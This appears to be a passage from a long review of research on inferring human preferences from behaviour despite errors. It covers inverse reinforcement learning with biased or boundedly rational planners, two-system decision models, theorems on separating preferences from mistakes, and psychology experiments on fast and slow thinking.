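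The program calculates how probable each of many possible agents is given the path. The agents differ in their tastes, beliefs about which places are open, discount rates and noise levels. For Alice's path, the program finds that either she makes very large random errors, or she is Naive and values the café more than the donut. She cannot value it much more, or she would have resisted the donut. She also passed up a nearer donut shop, which makes a simple love of donuts unlikely. Beth's detour is harder to interpret because it leads past a noodle shop. If that shop is closed, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

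Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's, after two earlier walks that suggested she liked the café, and rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. In the second, 31 people saw Alice's path and 40 saw Beth's, without the earlier walks, and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked these three kinds of explanation highest.

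The third experiment used the three meals described earlier, two at a donut shop and one at the café. Of 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café, close to the program's probability of 0.59. The margin of error was ±7 points, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

Agreement with human judges is weaker evidence than recovering a reward function that a programmer wrote down. People might share the program's mistakes, and the commuter experiment by Gershman and colleagues suggests that people overlook habits. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

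One hyperbolic system is hard to tell apart from two exponential ones because their discounting can look alike. If two systems discount by factors of 0.99 and 0.6 per step, the average of their weights for rewards one, two and three steps away is 0.80, 0.67 and 0.59. A hyperbolic discounter who divides by one plus a quarter of the delay gives those rewards weights of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.57. At ten steps the weights are 0.46 for the two systems and 0.29 for the hyperbolic discounter, so an observer would need to see choices about fairly distant rewards to distinguish them. Peysakhovich argues that two systems can also differ over risk, generosity and moral questions, which hyperbolic discounting doesn't cover because they involve no delay.

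Knowing that a person discounts hyperbolically may not be enough to tell what is good for them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit is 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive agent buys the membership but doesn't exercise, a sophisticated one doesn't buy it, and a third type, which they call resolute, buys it and exercises as planned.

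Suppose the naive agent chooses with some random error, and we watch it until we know exactly how often it makes each choice. We would see the same frequencies from an agent that enjoys buying memberships (a reward of 1), slightly dislikes exercise (−1.5) and gets a small benefit from it (1). For this agent, too, buying is worth 1 and exercising at the gym is worth −1. Without discounting, the first agent would gain 14 by exercising and the second would lose 0.5. A helpful system should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it can't tell them apart by their behaviour at the gym. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all environments of the type they study, for any reward function and however much data the observer has.

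### Learning the errors from data

All of these methods assume that the programmer knows what kind of mistake people make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it because the work takes longer than expected. A program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

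Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, so that it could learn how the agent turns goals into behaviour. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards for each of 1,000 further policies until the network's output matched that policy. In the other version, they used no true rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

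Without that starting point, the second version obtained less than 3% of the available reward. An agent that pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like one that pursues the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. This is a simple case of the general proof that behaviour alone cannot separate errors from preferences.

The tests used random grids of 14 by 14 squares and twelve kinds of simulated agent. Six made no random errors: a perfect planner, two hyperbolic discounters (naive and sophisticated), a short-sighted agent, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated this. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner could obtain using the inferred rewards. The table gives averages for each group of six.

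| Method of Shah and colleagues | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the planner, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation in place of a network | 96% | 48% |

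For agents without random errors, learning the planner was no better than assuming a perfect one. Most of these agents end up at the best square whatever their bias, and that square is nearly all an observer needs to find. Learning helped much more with noisy agents, especially the hyperbolic discounters. For the noisy naive discounter, learning the bias required examples with known rewards. The network that had them scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for the one that assumed noisy rationality and 75.8% for the one that learned without known rewards.

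Shah and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that the network's inaccuracy outweighs anything it learns about biases. They based this on a perfect planner, for which the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learned one about 87%. The left column supports their conclusion, but in the right column the exact calculation does badly, apparently because it treats random errors as intentional. An exact planner with a suitable noise setting might do well in both columns.

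The later *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the network's weakness as a planner by not learning a planner. It trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The method came close to the maximum on the grids of Shah and colleagues. It also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, even though the arm in the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal and never picked anything up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards covered on average 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards.

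The same experiments suggest that consistent errors are less harmful than random ones once an observer has learned the pattern. An observer who knows that an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its target can work out the target exactly, which isn't possible if the arm mostly moves at random. If the observer assumes noisy rationality instead, consistent errors are more harmful than random ones.

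The method depends on the paired examples, which Schwarzer and colleagues took from a simulator that supplies the true rewards. The behaviour being interpreted must also resemble the behaviour in the examples. To apply the method to the guest with the chips, someone would first need examples of other guests whose real wishes about snacks were already known.

### How much thinking an agent does

People also make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models agents that plan a little, act, and then plan again. An observer using this model can infer an agent's goal even when the agent doubles back or permanently fails to reach it. The observer also needs less computation than one who assumes optimal behaviour and so has to compute the perfect plan for every goal the agent might have.

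Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both an agent's goal and how much it plans. They imagine an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star when the way there is easy to find, but settles for a blue one when finding the way to the orange star takes more search, even though the orange star is no further away. Noisy rationality cannot explain this switch because its odds depend only on what each option is worth, but a limit on how many moves the agent looks ahead can.

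In principle, the observer has to work out what the agent would do under every possible limit. This takes little computation for planning methods that improve an answer step by step, because a single run up to the largest limit also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

Jacob and colleagues simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits of unknown value. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a noisy-rationality model. It also recovered the agents' planning limits almost perfectly. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred values of the exits, which means the goals were harder to recover than the planning limits.

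They also used records of real people. In 948 games with almost 47,000 rounds, one player described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. The planning limit here is how many steps of "what will the listener think I mean?" a speaker reasons through. The model inferred that the weakest pairs spoke literally and that stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener, although it was hardly better than noisy rationality at identifying the colour (84.0% against 83.9%). In chess, the inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. These results are encouraging evidence that the method measures something real about deliberation. But every chess player wants to win, so the chess games do not test whether the method can discover what someone wants.

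Attention is also limited. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated drivers who plan as if some of the objects on the road were not there. With 1,000 such drivers on a small grid, the method was fairly accurate at recovering their tendencies to notice or ignore ice and traffic cones. It was less accurate for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers attended to them whatever their general tendency.

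Banerjee and colleagues then ran an ordinary IRL program on 100 trips by a driver who tends to ignore ice. The program was given the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice. The best fit it found was a driver who used only one of the two ice patches and sometimes never arrived, whereas the original driver used both patches about equally. No bonus for ice reproduced the behaviour of someone who hadn't noticed the ice. A careful observer would at least see that this model fits badly, but there was no such obvious sign of a problem when ordinary IRL was applied to the donut eaters.

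The method also worked on ten traffic scenes from real roads, where about twelve minutes of simulated driving were enough to estimate a driver's tendencies. But Banerjee and colleagues supply the reward function and infer only the bias, leaving inference of both at once to future work. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) likewise takes the rewards as known and estimates the discount function, which describes a person's impatience, from when the person switches actions.

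Some errors disappear with practice, so a person's early choices are a poorer guide to their preferences than later ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the learner's reward and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

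### Adding an option to the menu

Peysakhovich's method separates the two systems by varying the delay. A more recent model from economics does it by varying the number of options. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that System 2 makes the decision with probability α and always picks the best option. Otherwise System 1 picks at random, in proportion to a weight w that reflects how attractive or noticeable each option is. The probability of choosing x from a menu is

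P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) ÷ [the sum of w over the menu] + α if x is System 2's favourite

The method relies on the last term. When the menu grows, System 1's attention spreads over more options, but System 2's whole share still goes to its favourite. Adding a third option therefore raises the odds of choosing the best option over either of the others, whereas under noisy rationality these odds stay the same. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if the two systems produce people's choices in this way, choices from menus of two and three options determine α, the weights and System 2's complete ranking.

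In their example there are four options, x, y, z and t, with α at 0.2. System 2 prefers x, but x has a weight of only 0.1, while the others have 0.3 each. The person chooses x 40% of the time from any pair that includes it. When the options are x, y and z, the person chooses x 31% of the time and each of the others 34%. Adding z raises the odds of x against y from 0.67 to 0.92, which reveals that System 2 prefers x, although an analyst who went by frequency would rank it last. The model also predicts that the person will choose x most often from all four options, at 28% against 24% for each of the rest.

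Masatlioglu and Vu report that the model fitted an existing set of human choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models did. The proof needs strong assumptions. System 2 never errs in the basic model, and its chance of taking over does not depend on the number of options. Masatlioglu and Vu also point out that the formula has other interpretations. It equally describes a shopper who follows somebody else's recommended ranking one time in five and otherwise picks whatever catches the eye. Even an observer who recovered that ranking perfectly would learn only the recommender's opinion.

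## Theorems on separating preferences from errors

In the simulations, the inference programs were either given the kind of errors an agent made or learned it from examples with known goals. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without either source of information. Their observer understands the environment perfectly and already knows the person's complete policy, so watching the person would teach it nothing more.

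### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

A decomposition of a policy π is a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π. The observer has to find the pair that describes the person. In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π, and that every planner that can produce π does so from at least one reward function.

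The proof takes two lines. The first part holds because there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second part only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π.

Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Suppose the party guest eats chips whenever the bowl is within reach and otherwise stays seated. Every row of this table produces that behaviour.

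| Planner | Reward function | What the guest wants |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in when the bowl is within reach | Stopping is worth more than eating | To stop eating |
| Ignores rewards and returns the policy | 0 for every action | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what the guest does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else |

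Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. They are implausible as psychology but fit the data perfectly, and each would mislead a system trying to help. The guest never makes a mistake in the second and third rows, so there is nothing to help with, while everything the guest does in the last row is a mistake.

IRL has other, milder ambiguities. For instance, adding 100 to every reward does not change what the person should do. Some ambiguities disappear if the observer watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. More environments do not help separate preferences from errors, because the planner could be degenerate in all of them.

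Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show that an AI cannot find a policy that is reasonably safe whatever the person wants. The theorem concerns regret, the gap between the best total reward available and the total that a policy earns. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

### Why simplicity may not help

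Scientists face a similar problem. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest decomposition too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple, by this measure, as the simplest pair that fits the person's policy. Suppose the shortest program for the simplest pair is a million bits long. A slightly longer program can run that one, apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy, and then output a reward of zero and a planner that returns this policy whatever its input. If these extra steps take 100 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, which is 100 more than the simplest pair.

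The sign of the reward is also a problem. Let −p be the planner that maps each reward function R to the policy that p produces for −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the minus signs cancel. Adding them barely lengthens the program, however complicated the person is. So for every sensible account of what someone wants and how they fall short, there is an almost equally simple account on which they want the opposite, and a system that acted on this second account would work against them.

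These results depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes pages to write. For any two languages, the difference in length has a fixed limit, but that limit can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like negating a function or finding a maximum are short. Most people would accept this restriction, since designing the special language would require already knowing the correct pair, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

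The other weak point is that they conjecture, rather than prove, that the correct pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate pairs. They have shown that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any other, but they also need this conjecture to conclude that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs. They argue for it partly from the detail that a correct pair has to contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. On this view, a decomposition contains information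 about whoever made it, as well as the information in the policy.

These points show that the correct pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. If the brain produces behaviour by pursuing goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might be the one that describes those goals and flaws. The degenerate pairs would then be a little longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the odds, so even 100 extra bits would make them far less likely. The argument about signs is harder to answer, because a planner that picks the lowest value needs no more code than one that picks the highest. Any small difference in length would come from the notation, not the person.

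People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions not learned from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would settle the rest. Armstrong later looked for such assumptions in people's preferences about their own preferences.

### Unlimited data

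Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still far from solved.

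More data normally helps by making a model more accurate, but here the model is already perfect and can only reproduce the person's behaviour. To do better than the person, an AI has to know which parts of that behaviour to keep and which to discard. This information has to come entirely from the model of mistakes, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair" and not an afterthought. He doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

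Asking the person does not solve this problem, because the table already contains their answers to every question anyone could ask. When those answers conflict with each other or with what the person does, an observer still has to decide which to believe, and in which circumstances.

No obvious fact about the brain would settle the matter either. Christiano suggests that the most likely principled answer to "what is the human brain optimizing?" is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue. He also thinks cognitive science may show that the question is not well defined.

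Christiano's argument is compatible with IRL succeeding in narrow domains. People driving from one place to another behave fairly rationally, and a simple model of their errors is close to the truth, which may be why IRL works well for recommending routes. Christiano doubts that the approach can extend to designing a city or running a company.

### Which system is the person

Two-system models add an assumption to the behavioural data. They assume a particular kind of planner, in which one system has goals and the other interferes with pursuing them. This assumption rules out the degenerate pairs, but a short derivation from Peysakhovich's formula shows that it still does not identify a person's preferences.

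Let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be the total discounted rewards that System 1 and System 2 expect from a policy π. When System 1 is sophisticated, the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

V₂(π) − ψ × [the best V₁ available − V₁(π)]

The best V₁ available does not depend on which policy the agent picks, so the agent simply maximises V₂ + ψV₁, as Peysakhovich notes. Now divide by ψ, which is positive. This changes the numbers but not their order, so the same policy also maximises V₁ + (1/ψ)V₂. Subtracting another constant gives

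V₁(π) − (1/ψ) × [the best V₂ available − V₂(π)]

This is the original formula with the two systems exchanged. It describes a person who has System 1's goals and incurs a penalty of 1/ψ whenever they depart from System 2's preferences.

The donut example illustrates the exchange. In the original version, the person wants to keep to a diet and ψ is 3. The donut scores −1 today and the kale scores −2, so the person eats the donut. In the exchanged version, the person likes donuts, and an anxious inner voice subtracts one third of a unit for every unit of dietary value lost. The donut is then worth 1 − ⅓ × 2 = ⅓ and the kale is worth 0, so the person again eats the donut. With the same discount rates as before, tomorrow's donut is worth 0.6 − ⅓ × 1.98 = −0.06 and the kale is still worth 0, so the person again commits to kale.

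Random errors do not help an observer tell the two accounts apart. Every difference in value is now a third of its former size, so an observer who also divides the noise parameter by three gets identical probabilities for every choice. The observer can still detect one patient and one impatient component, but the two accounts call for opposite kinds of help. A good assistant would take the donuts away under the first account and help the person stop worrying about them under the second.

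The symmetry fails when System 1 is naive, because the cost of each step then depends on what System 1 wrongly expects to happen next, and exchanging the systems would change the path. It can also fail if the person counts the effort of future self-control as a cost. Someone who would resist the donut anyway might then pay to have it removed to avoid the struggle. With the systems exchanged, someone who would eat the donut anyway might pay to have the kale removed to avoid the guilt. An observer who saw either purchase could work out which system imposes the cost, but would need a further assumption to conclude that the other system's goals are the person's own.

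### A model with a unique answer

Masatlioglu and Vu seem to prove the opposite. If choices follow their two-system formula, only one combination of α (the chance that System 2 makes the decision), System 1 weights and System 2 ranking can produce them.

In their example, System 2 prefers x, although the person chooses it less often than y, z or t from every small menu. The person also chooses y over z, and z over t, 60% of the time. The changes in the odds when a third option is added to a pair reveal the whole ranking of x, y and z.

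| Odds | With two options | With all three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | 0.67 | 0.92 | Rise |
| y against z | 1.50 | 1.00 | Fall |
| z against x | 1.50 | 1.09 | Fall |

When the choice is between y and z, System 2 favours y. Once x is available, System 2 favours x instead, and y loses its advantage over z. Only x is favoured in every menu that includes it, so its odds rise. Each of the six possible rankings of three options produces its own pattern of rises and falls, and the ranking x, y, z produces this one.

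When all three options are present, System 2 never chooses y or z, and the person chooses them equally often, so they must have equal weights. System 1 alone would therefore choose z over y half the time. The person does so 40% of the time, so System 1 makes 80% of the choices and α is 1/5. Between x and y, the person chooses y 60% of the time, which is three quarters of System 1's 80%, so y has three times the weight of x. With t included, the weights are 1/10 for x and 3/10 for each of the others.

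With these numbers, x becomes the most popular choice from the full menu, with probability 4/5 × 1/10 + 1/5 = 7/25, against 6/25 for each of the others. If a shop kept adding poor options, x's share would never fall below 20%, whereas under noisy rationality it would approach zero.

A researcher can check whether data have the required form. The model rules out two of the eight conceivable patterns, those in which all three odds rise or all three fall. It also rules out any case in which adding an option makes another one more popular. Marketing researchers have found such cases, in which a product sells better next to a slightly inferior version of itself. To explain them, Masatlioglu and Vu have to extend the model so that some options are randomly unavailable or go unnoticed.

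### Fit to real choices

Masatlioglu and Vu fitted the model to five existing datasets. The table gives the adjusted R², which is roughly the share of variation in choices that a model explains, minus a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Covariance probit is similar to noisy rationality but more flexible, because the random errors for different options can differ in size and be correlated.

| Choices analysed by Masatlioglu and Vu | Noisy rationality | Covariance probit | Two-system model |
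|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier or later payments, 88 people | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Earlier or later payments, 102 people | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gambles, 145 people | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gambles, 87 people | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mates, 40 to 118 frogs per menu | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The two-system model fits well given how few parameters it has. On the first dataset it has four, while covariance probit has eight. Covariance probit fits the second set of gambles better, but it uses 43 parameters, compared with nine for the two-system model.

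A good fit is much weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that the model finds what people want. In the first dataset, the options ranged from 7 Dutch guilders in one week to 10 guilders in seven weeks, and people chose between two at a time. Recovering a ranking requires menus of three, so Masatlioglu and Vu instead assumed that System 2 prefers earlier payments. This was the most common pattern among the participants, but only 18% followed it. The fitted model puts System 2 in charge 62.5% of the time and gives System 1 a weight of 0.517 for the 10 guilders and 0.005 for the 7. In this model, the deliberate system is therefore impatient and the automatic system favors the largest and latest payment, which is the reverse of the roles Peysakhovich assigns.

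These are also averages over many people. If five people in eight always took the earlier payment and the rest chose by size with some random error, the totals would look much the same without anyone having two systems. The model also fits the frogs' choice of mates better than any of its rivals do, yet few people would say that frogs choose mates by slow deliberation. The formula evidently captures a pattern that can arise in several ways.

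### How both results can be true

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow every conceivable planner, Masatlioglu and Vu allow only one kind. Their uniqueness result holds for anyone whose choices follow the formula, but it relies on the assumption that System 2 picks the option it likes best. A System 2 with the opposite ranking that always picked its least favourite option would make exactly the same choices. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also get a definite answer from users' return visits to a platform by assuming which system decides to return.

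Small changes to the assumed form can also leave more than one possible answer. People may well deliberate less when a menu is long or the options are similar, so Masatlioglu and Vu consider a version in which α differs between menus. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 75% of the time, and chooses each option equally often when all three are available. This version can explain the data with x as System 2's favourite if System 2 makes 69% of the choices between x and y but only 6% of those between x and z. It can do so equally well with y or z as the favourite. More generally, with three options it can fit any choices as long as each option is sometimes chosen and the odds between options change from menu to menu, which noisy rationality does not allow.

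Assuming that the two systems rank the options in the same order restores uniqueness. But then the best option is the one the person chooses most often, so an observer has little need to model a second system.

Even when the formula is exactly right, the ranking may not be the person's own, as with the shopper who sometimes follows a recommendation. Masatlioglu and Vu also suggest an interpretation based on memory, in which the person chooses well when they recall their past experience and otherwise picks at random according to the weights. A helpful system should rely little on a recommender's ranking, but it should remind a forgetful person of what they already know.

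Another of their examples shows how an outsider could influence the ranking. An online shop lists five products, and customers take a high position as a sign of quality. The product that customers would otherwise like best has a utility of 2.5, and another that earns the shop more has a utility of 2. The shop puts the first product at the bottom of the list, where its position adds 0.75 for a total of 3.25, and the second at the top, where its position adds 1.35 for a total of 3.35. System 2 then picks the second product, so an observer who correctly inferred System 2's favourite would report the product that the shop had promoted.

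Avoiding models altogether is no safer. One approach without a model counts, for every possible ranking, how many better-ranked options the person passed over, and keeps the ranking with the lowest count. Masatlioglu and Vu construct a case in which System 2 is in charge 60% of the time and prefers x to y to z, but this method selects the ranking x, then z, then y. The method also makes an assumption about how people err, because it treats all departures from a ranking as mistakes to be minimised.

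### Slightly wrong models

Any workable method therefore has to assume something about the planner, and no realistic assumption will be exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how much a small error in that assumption can distort the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rankings are exactly opposite. They object to an earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues that compared reward functions number by number, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close as numbers but lead to opposite actions.

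For noisy rationality, they work out exactly which mistakes are tolerable. The inferred reward function is guaranteed to be close to the true one only if the person behaves like a noisily rational person with slightly different goals. The guest with the chips fails this test, because a noisily rational person who ate them nine times out of ten would prefer chips, and that goal is more than slightly different from the guest's.

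An observer who assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about the amount of noise by any margin and still rank all policies correctly. Small errors in other parts of the model can be much more serious.

The first kind concerns the behaviour itself. Suppose salad is worth 0.01 more than chips to one person and 0.01 less to another, with σ = 1. The first chooses salad 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. An observer whose record is off by half a percentage point could mistake one for the other and infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards has this weakness, and that the inferred reward function can be almost as wrong as possible. Such a small error can mislead an observer about goals that barely affect behaviour, though not about a strong preference in a single choice. Goals that barely affect behaviour can still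 be important, because large rewards can cancel each other out.

This is also why the discount rate matters. Suppose a treat brings 915 units of pleasure now and 1,000 units of harm one step later, and the person discounts by 0.91 per step. The treat is worth 915 − 910 = 5, so the person tends to take it. An observer who knows about the pleasure but assumes a discount rate of 0.90 must infer a harm of 910/0.90, or about 1,011, to get the same net value of 5. That overestimates the harm by only about 1%, but an assistant that plans for the person with the correct rate of 0.91 and the inferred harm values the treat at about −5 and withholds it.

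Skalse and Abate prove that for both optimal and noisily rational agents, any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more between the inferred and true reward functions. Treated as vectors, the two functions would point at least 60 degrees apart. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary by far more than 0.01. A two-system model has two discount rates, and either could be wrong. In the snack example, assuming a rate of 0.9 for System 1 when the true rate was 0.6 made both preferences look several times stronger than they were, but did not reverse them.

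The same holds for mistakes about what actions lead to. A gamble that wins 100 with a probability of 90% and loses 900 otherwise is worth nothing on average. If the chance of losing is 11% instead of 10%, it is worth −10. An observer who is slightly wrong about the risks can therefore misread why someone accepts or refuses the gamble.

These theorems describe worst cases, showing that badly wrong answers are consistent with the data but not that an IRL program will usually arrive at one. The strict measure of distance also counts disagreements about policies that nobody would ever follow. Skalse and Abate suggest that the results might improve if observers left out some reward functions, such as those with huge rewards that almost cancel. The observer would then have to be sure that the person's real reward function was not one of those left out, and someone who works through a miserable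 year for the sake of a career may have a reward function of that kind.

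## Psychological experiments on whether people have two systems

Theorems can show what follows if people have two systems with different goals, but testing whether they do requires experiments on people.

Popular accounts of logical errors, moral judgment and generosity all assume that some responses require deliberation and that the fast system can't produce them. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this assumption "exclusivity". Psychologists have mostly tested it by interfering with slow thinking. They hurry people, or give them something to memorise, and see which responses disappear.

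### Generosity under time pressure

In a public goods game, four strangers each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so a selfish player gives nothing, although the group does best if everyone gives everything. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak reported ten studies using games of this kind. People who decided faster gave more, and people who were hurried gave more than people who were made to wait. They proposed that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so people learn to cooperate intuitively and become selfish only when they reflect.

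If they were right, a system that inferred people's values from System 2 would conclude that people care less about others than their first impulses suggest.

Early attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* reported the same effect even when the experimenters described the game as a competition that a player could win only by not contributing. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester found no effect in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) then combined 21 new runs of one of the original studies, all with plans registered in advance. The table shows how much more people contributed under time pressure, in percentage points.

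| People included | Original study | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, whether or not they kept to the time limit | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The two results for the replications differ so much because 65.9% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those who had to wait answered too soon. Suppose that a third of people are quick by temperament and give 60% of their money, that the rest are slow and give 45%, and that deadlines affect nobody's generosity. The average gift is 50%. If the researchers drop everyone who misses the deadline, the hurried group contains only quick people and gives 60%. Nearly everyone can wait when told to, so the other group still gives 50%. The groups then differ by ten points, although the deadline did not cause the gap. The replication team concluded that the results fit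 selection of this kind and no effect of time pressure on cooperation.

An observer who sorts recorded choices into fast and slow ones can make the same mistake, because the fast choices may come from different people than the slow ones.

Limiting deliberation may make people slightly more generous. De Neys cites a later meta-analysis by Rand in which it increased generous choices by 3.1% on average. But Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, objected that the usual time limits are too weak to prevent all deliberation. In their two experiments, which used extreme time pressure or tired out people's self-control beforehand, spontaneous reactions tended to be selfish. Capraro and Cococcioni suggest that people cooperate only after a little thought. Other researchers have long argued that sharing takes deliberate control of selfish impulses. A programmer deciding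 which system contains a person's generosity could find published experiments to support either answer.

### Answering twice

In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) asked people to answer each problem twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after thinking for as long as they liked. They did this because comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one cannot show how any individual's answer develops. They ran four experiments, with 101, 104, 99 and 115 participants recruited online.

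In one kind of problem, a person drawn at random from a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers is described as "strong". The description suggests a boxer, but a boxer is more likely only if strength is more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers. The other kind asks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, "roses are flowers" is true but does not follow from the premises that all flowers need water and that roses need water. Each participant also solved control problems in which intuition and logic favoured the same answer.

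The first experiment simply told people to answer at once. The second added a deadline of three seconds, about as long as 52 other people had needed just to read a problem and click on something. In the third, participants had to remember a pattern of four dots while they gave their first answer. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots. These are the averages for problems in which intuition and logic conflicted:

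| First answer, then final answer | Engineers and boxers | Premises and conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Correct, correct | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong, correct | 10% | 6% |
| Correct, wrong | 3% | 4% |

The top row fits the traditional account, in which people stay with a mistaken intuition because they fail to correct it. The correct answers do not fit this account, because three quarters of the correct final answers to the first kind of problem, and 88% of those to the second, had been correct from the start. Making deliberation harder did not make such answers less common. On the problems with premises and conclusions, people answered 35% correctly both times in the first experiment and 50% in the fourth.

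Some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. The control problems can be used to estimate how many at most, because intuition gives the right answer to them, while guesses are wrong half the time. At most 10% of first answers to the control problems about groups were wrong, and at most 27% of those about premises. If people guessed as often on the other problems as on the control problems, guesses can explain up to 10 of the 33 percentage points of correct first answers about groups and up to 27 of the 46 about premises. The evidence from engineers and boxers is therefore stronger than the evidence from premises.

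Bago and De Neys also discarded answers that missed the deadline, a step that had misled researchers in the giving experiments. In the experiment with only a deadline, 12% of answers were late. Counting them all as wrong would reduce the share of group problems solved correctly both times from 25% to 22%, so the result would still hold.

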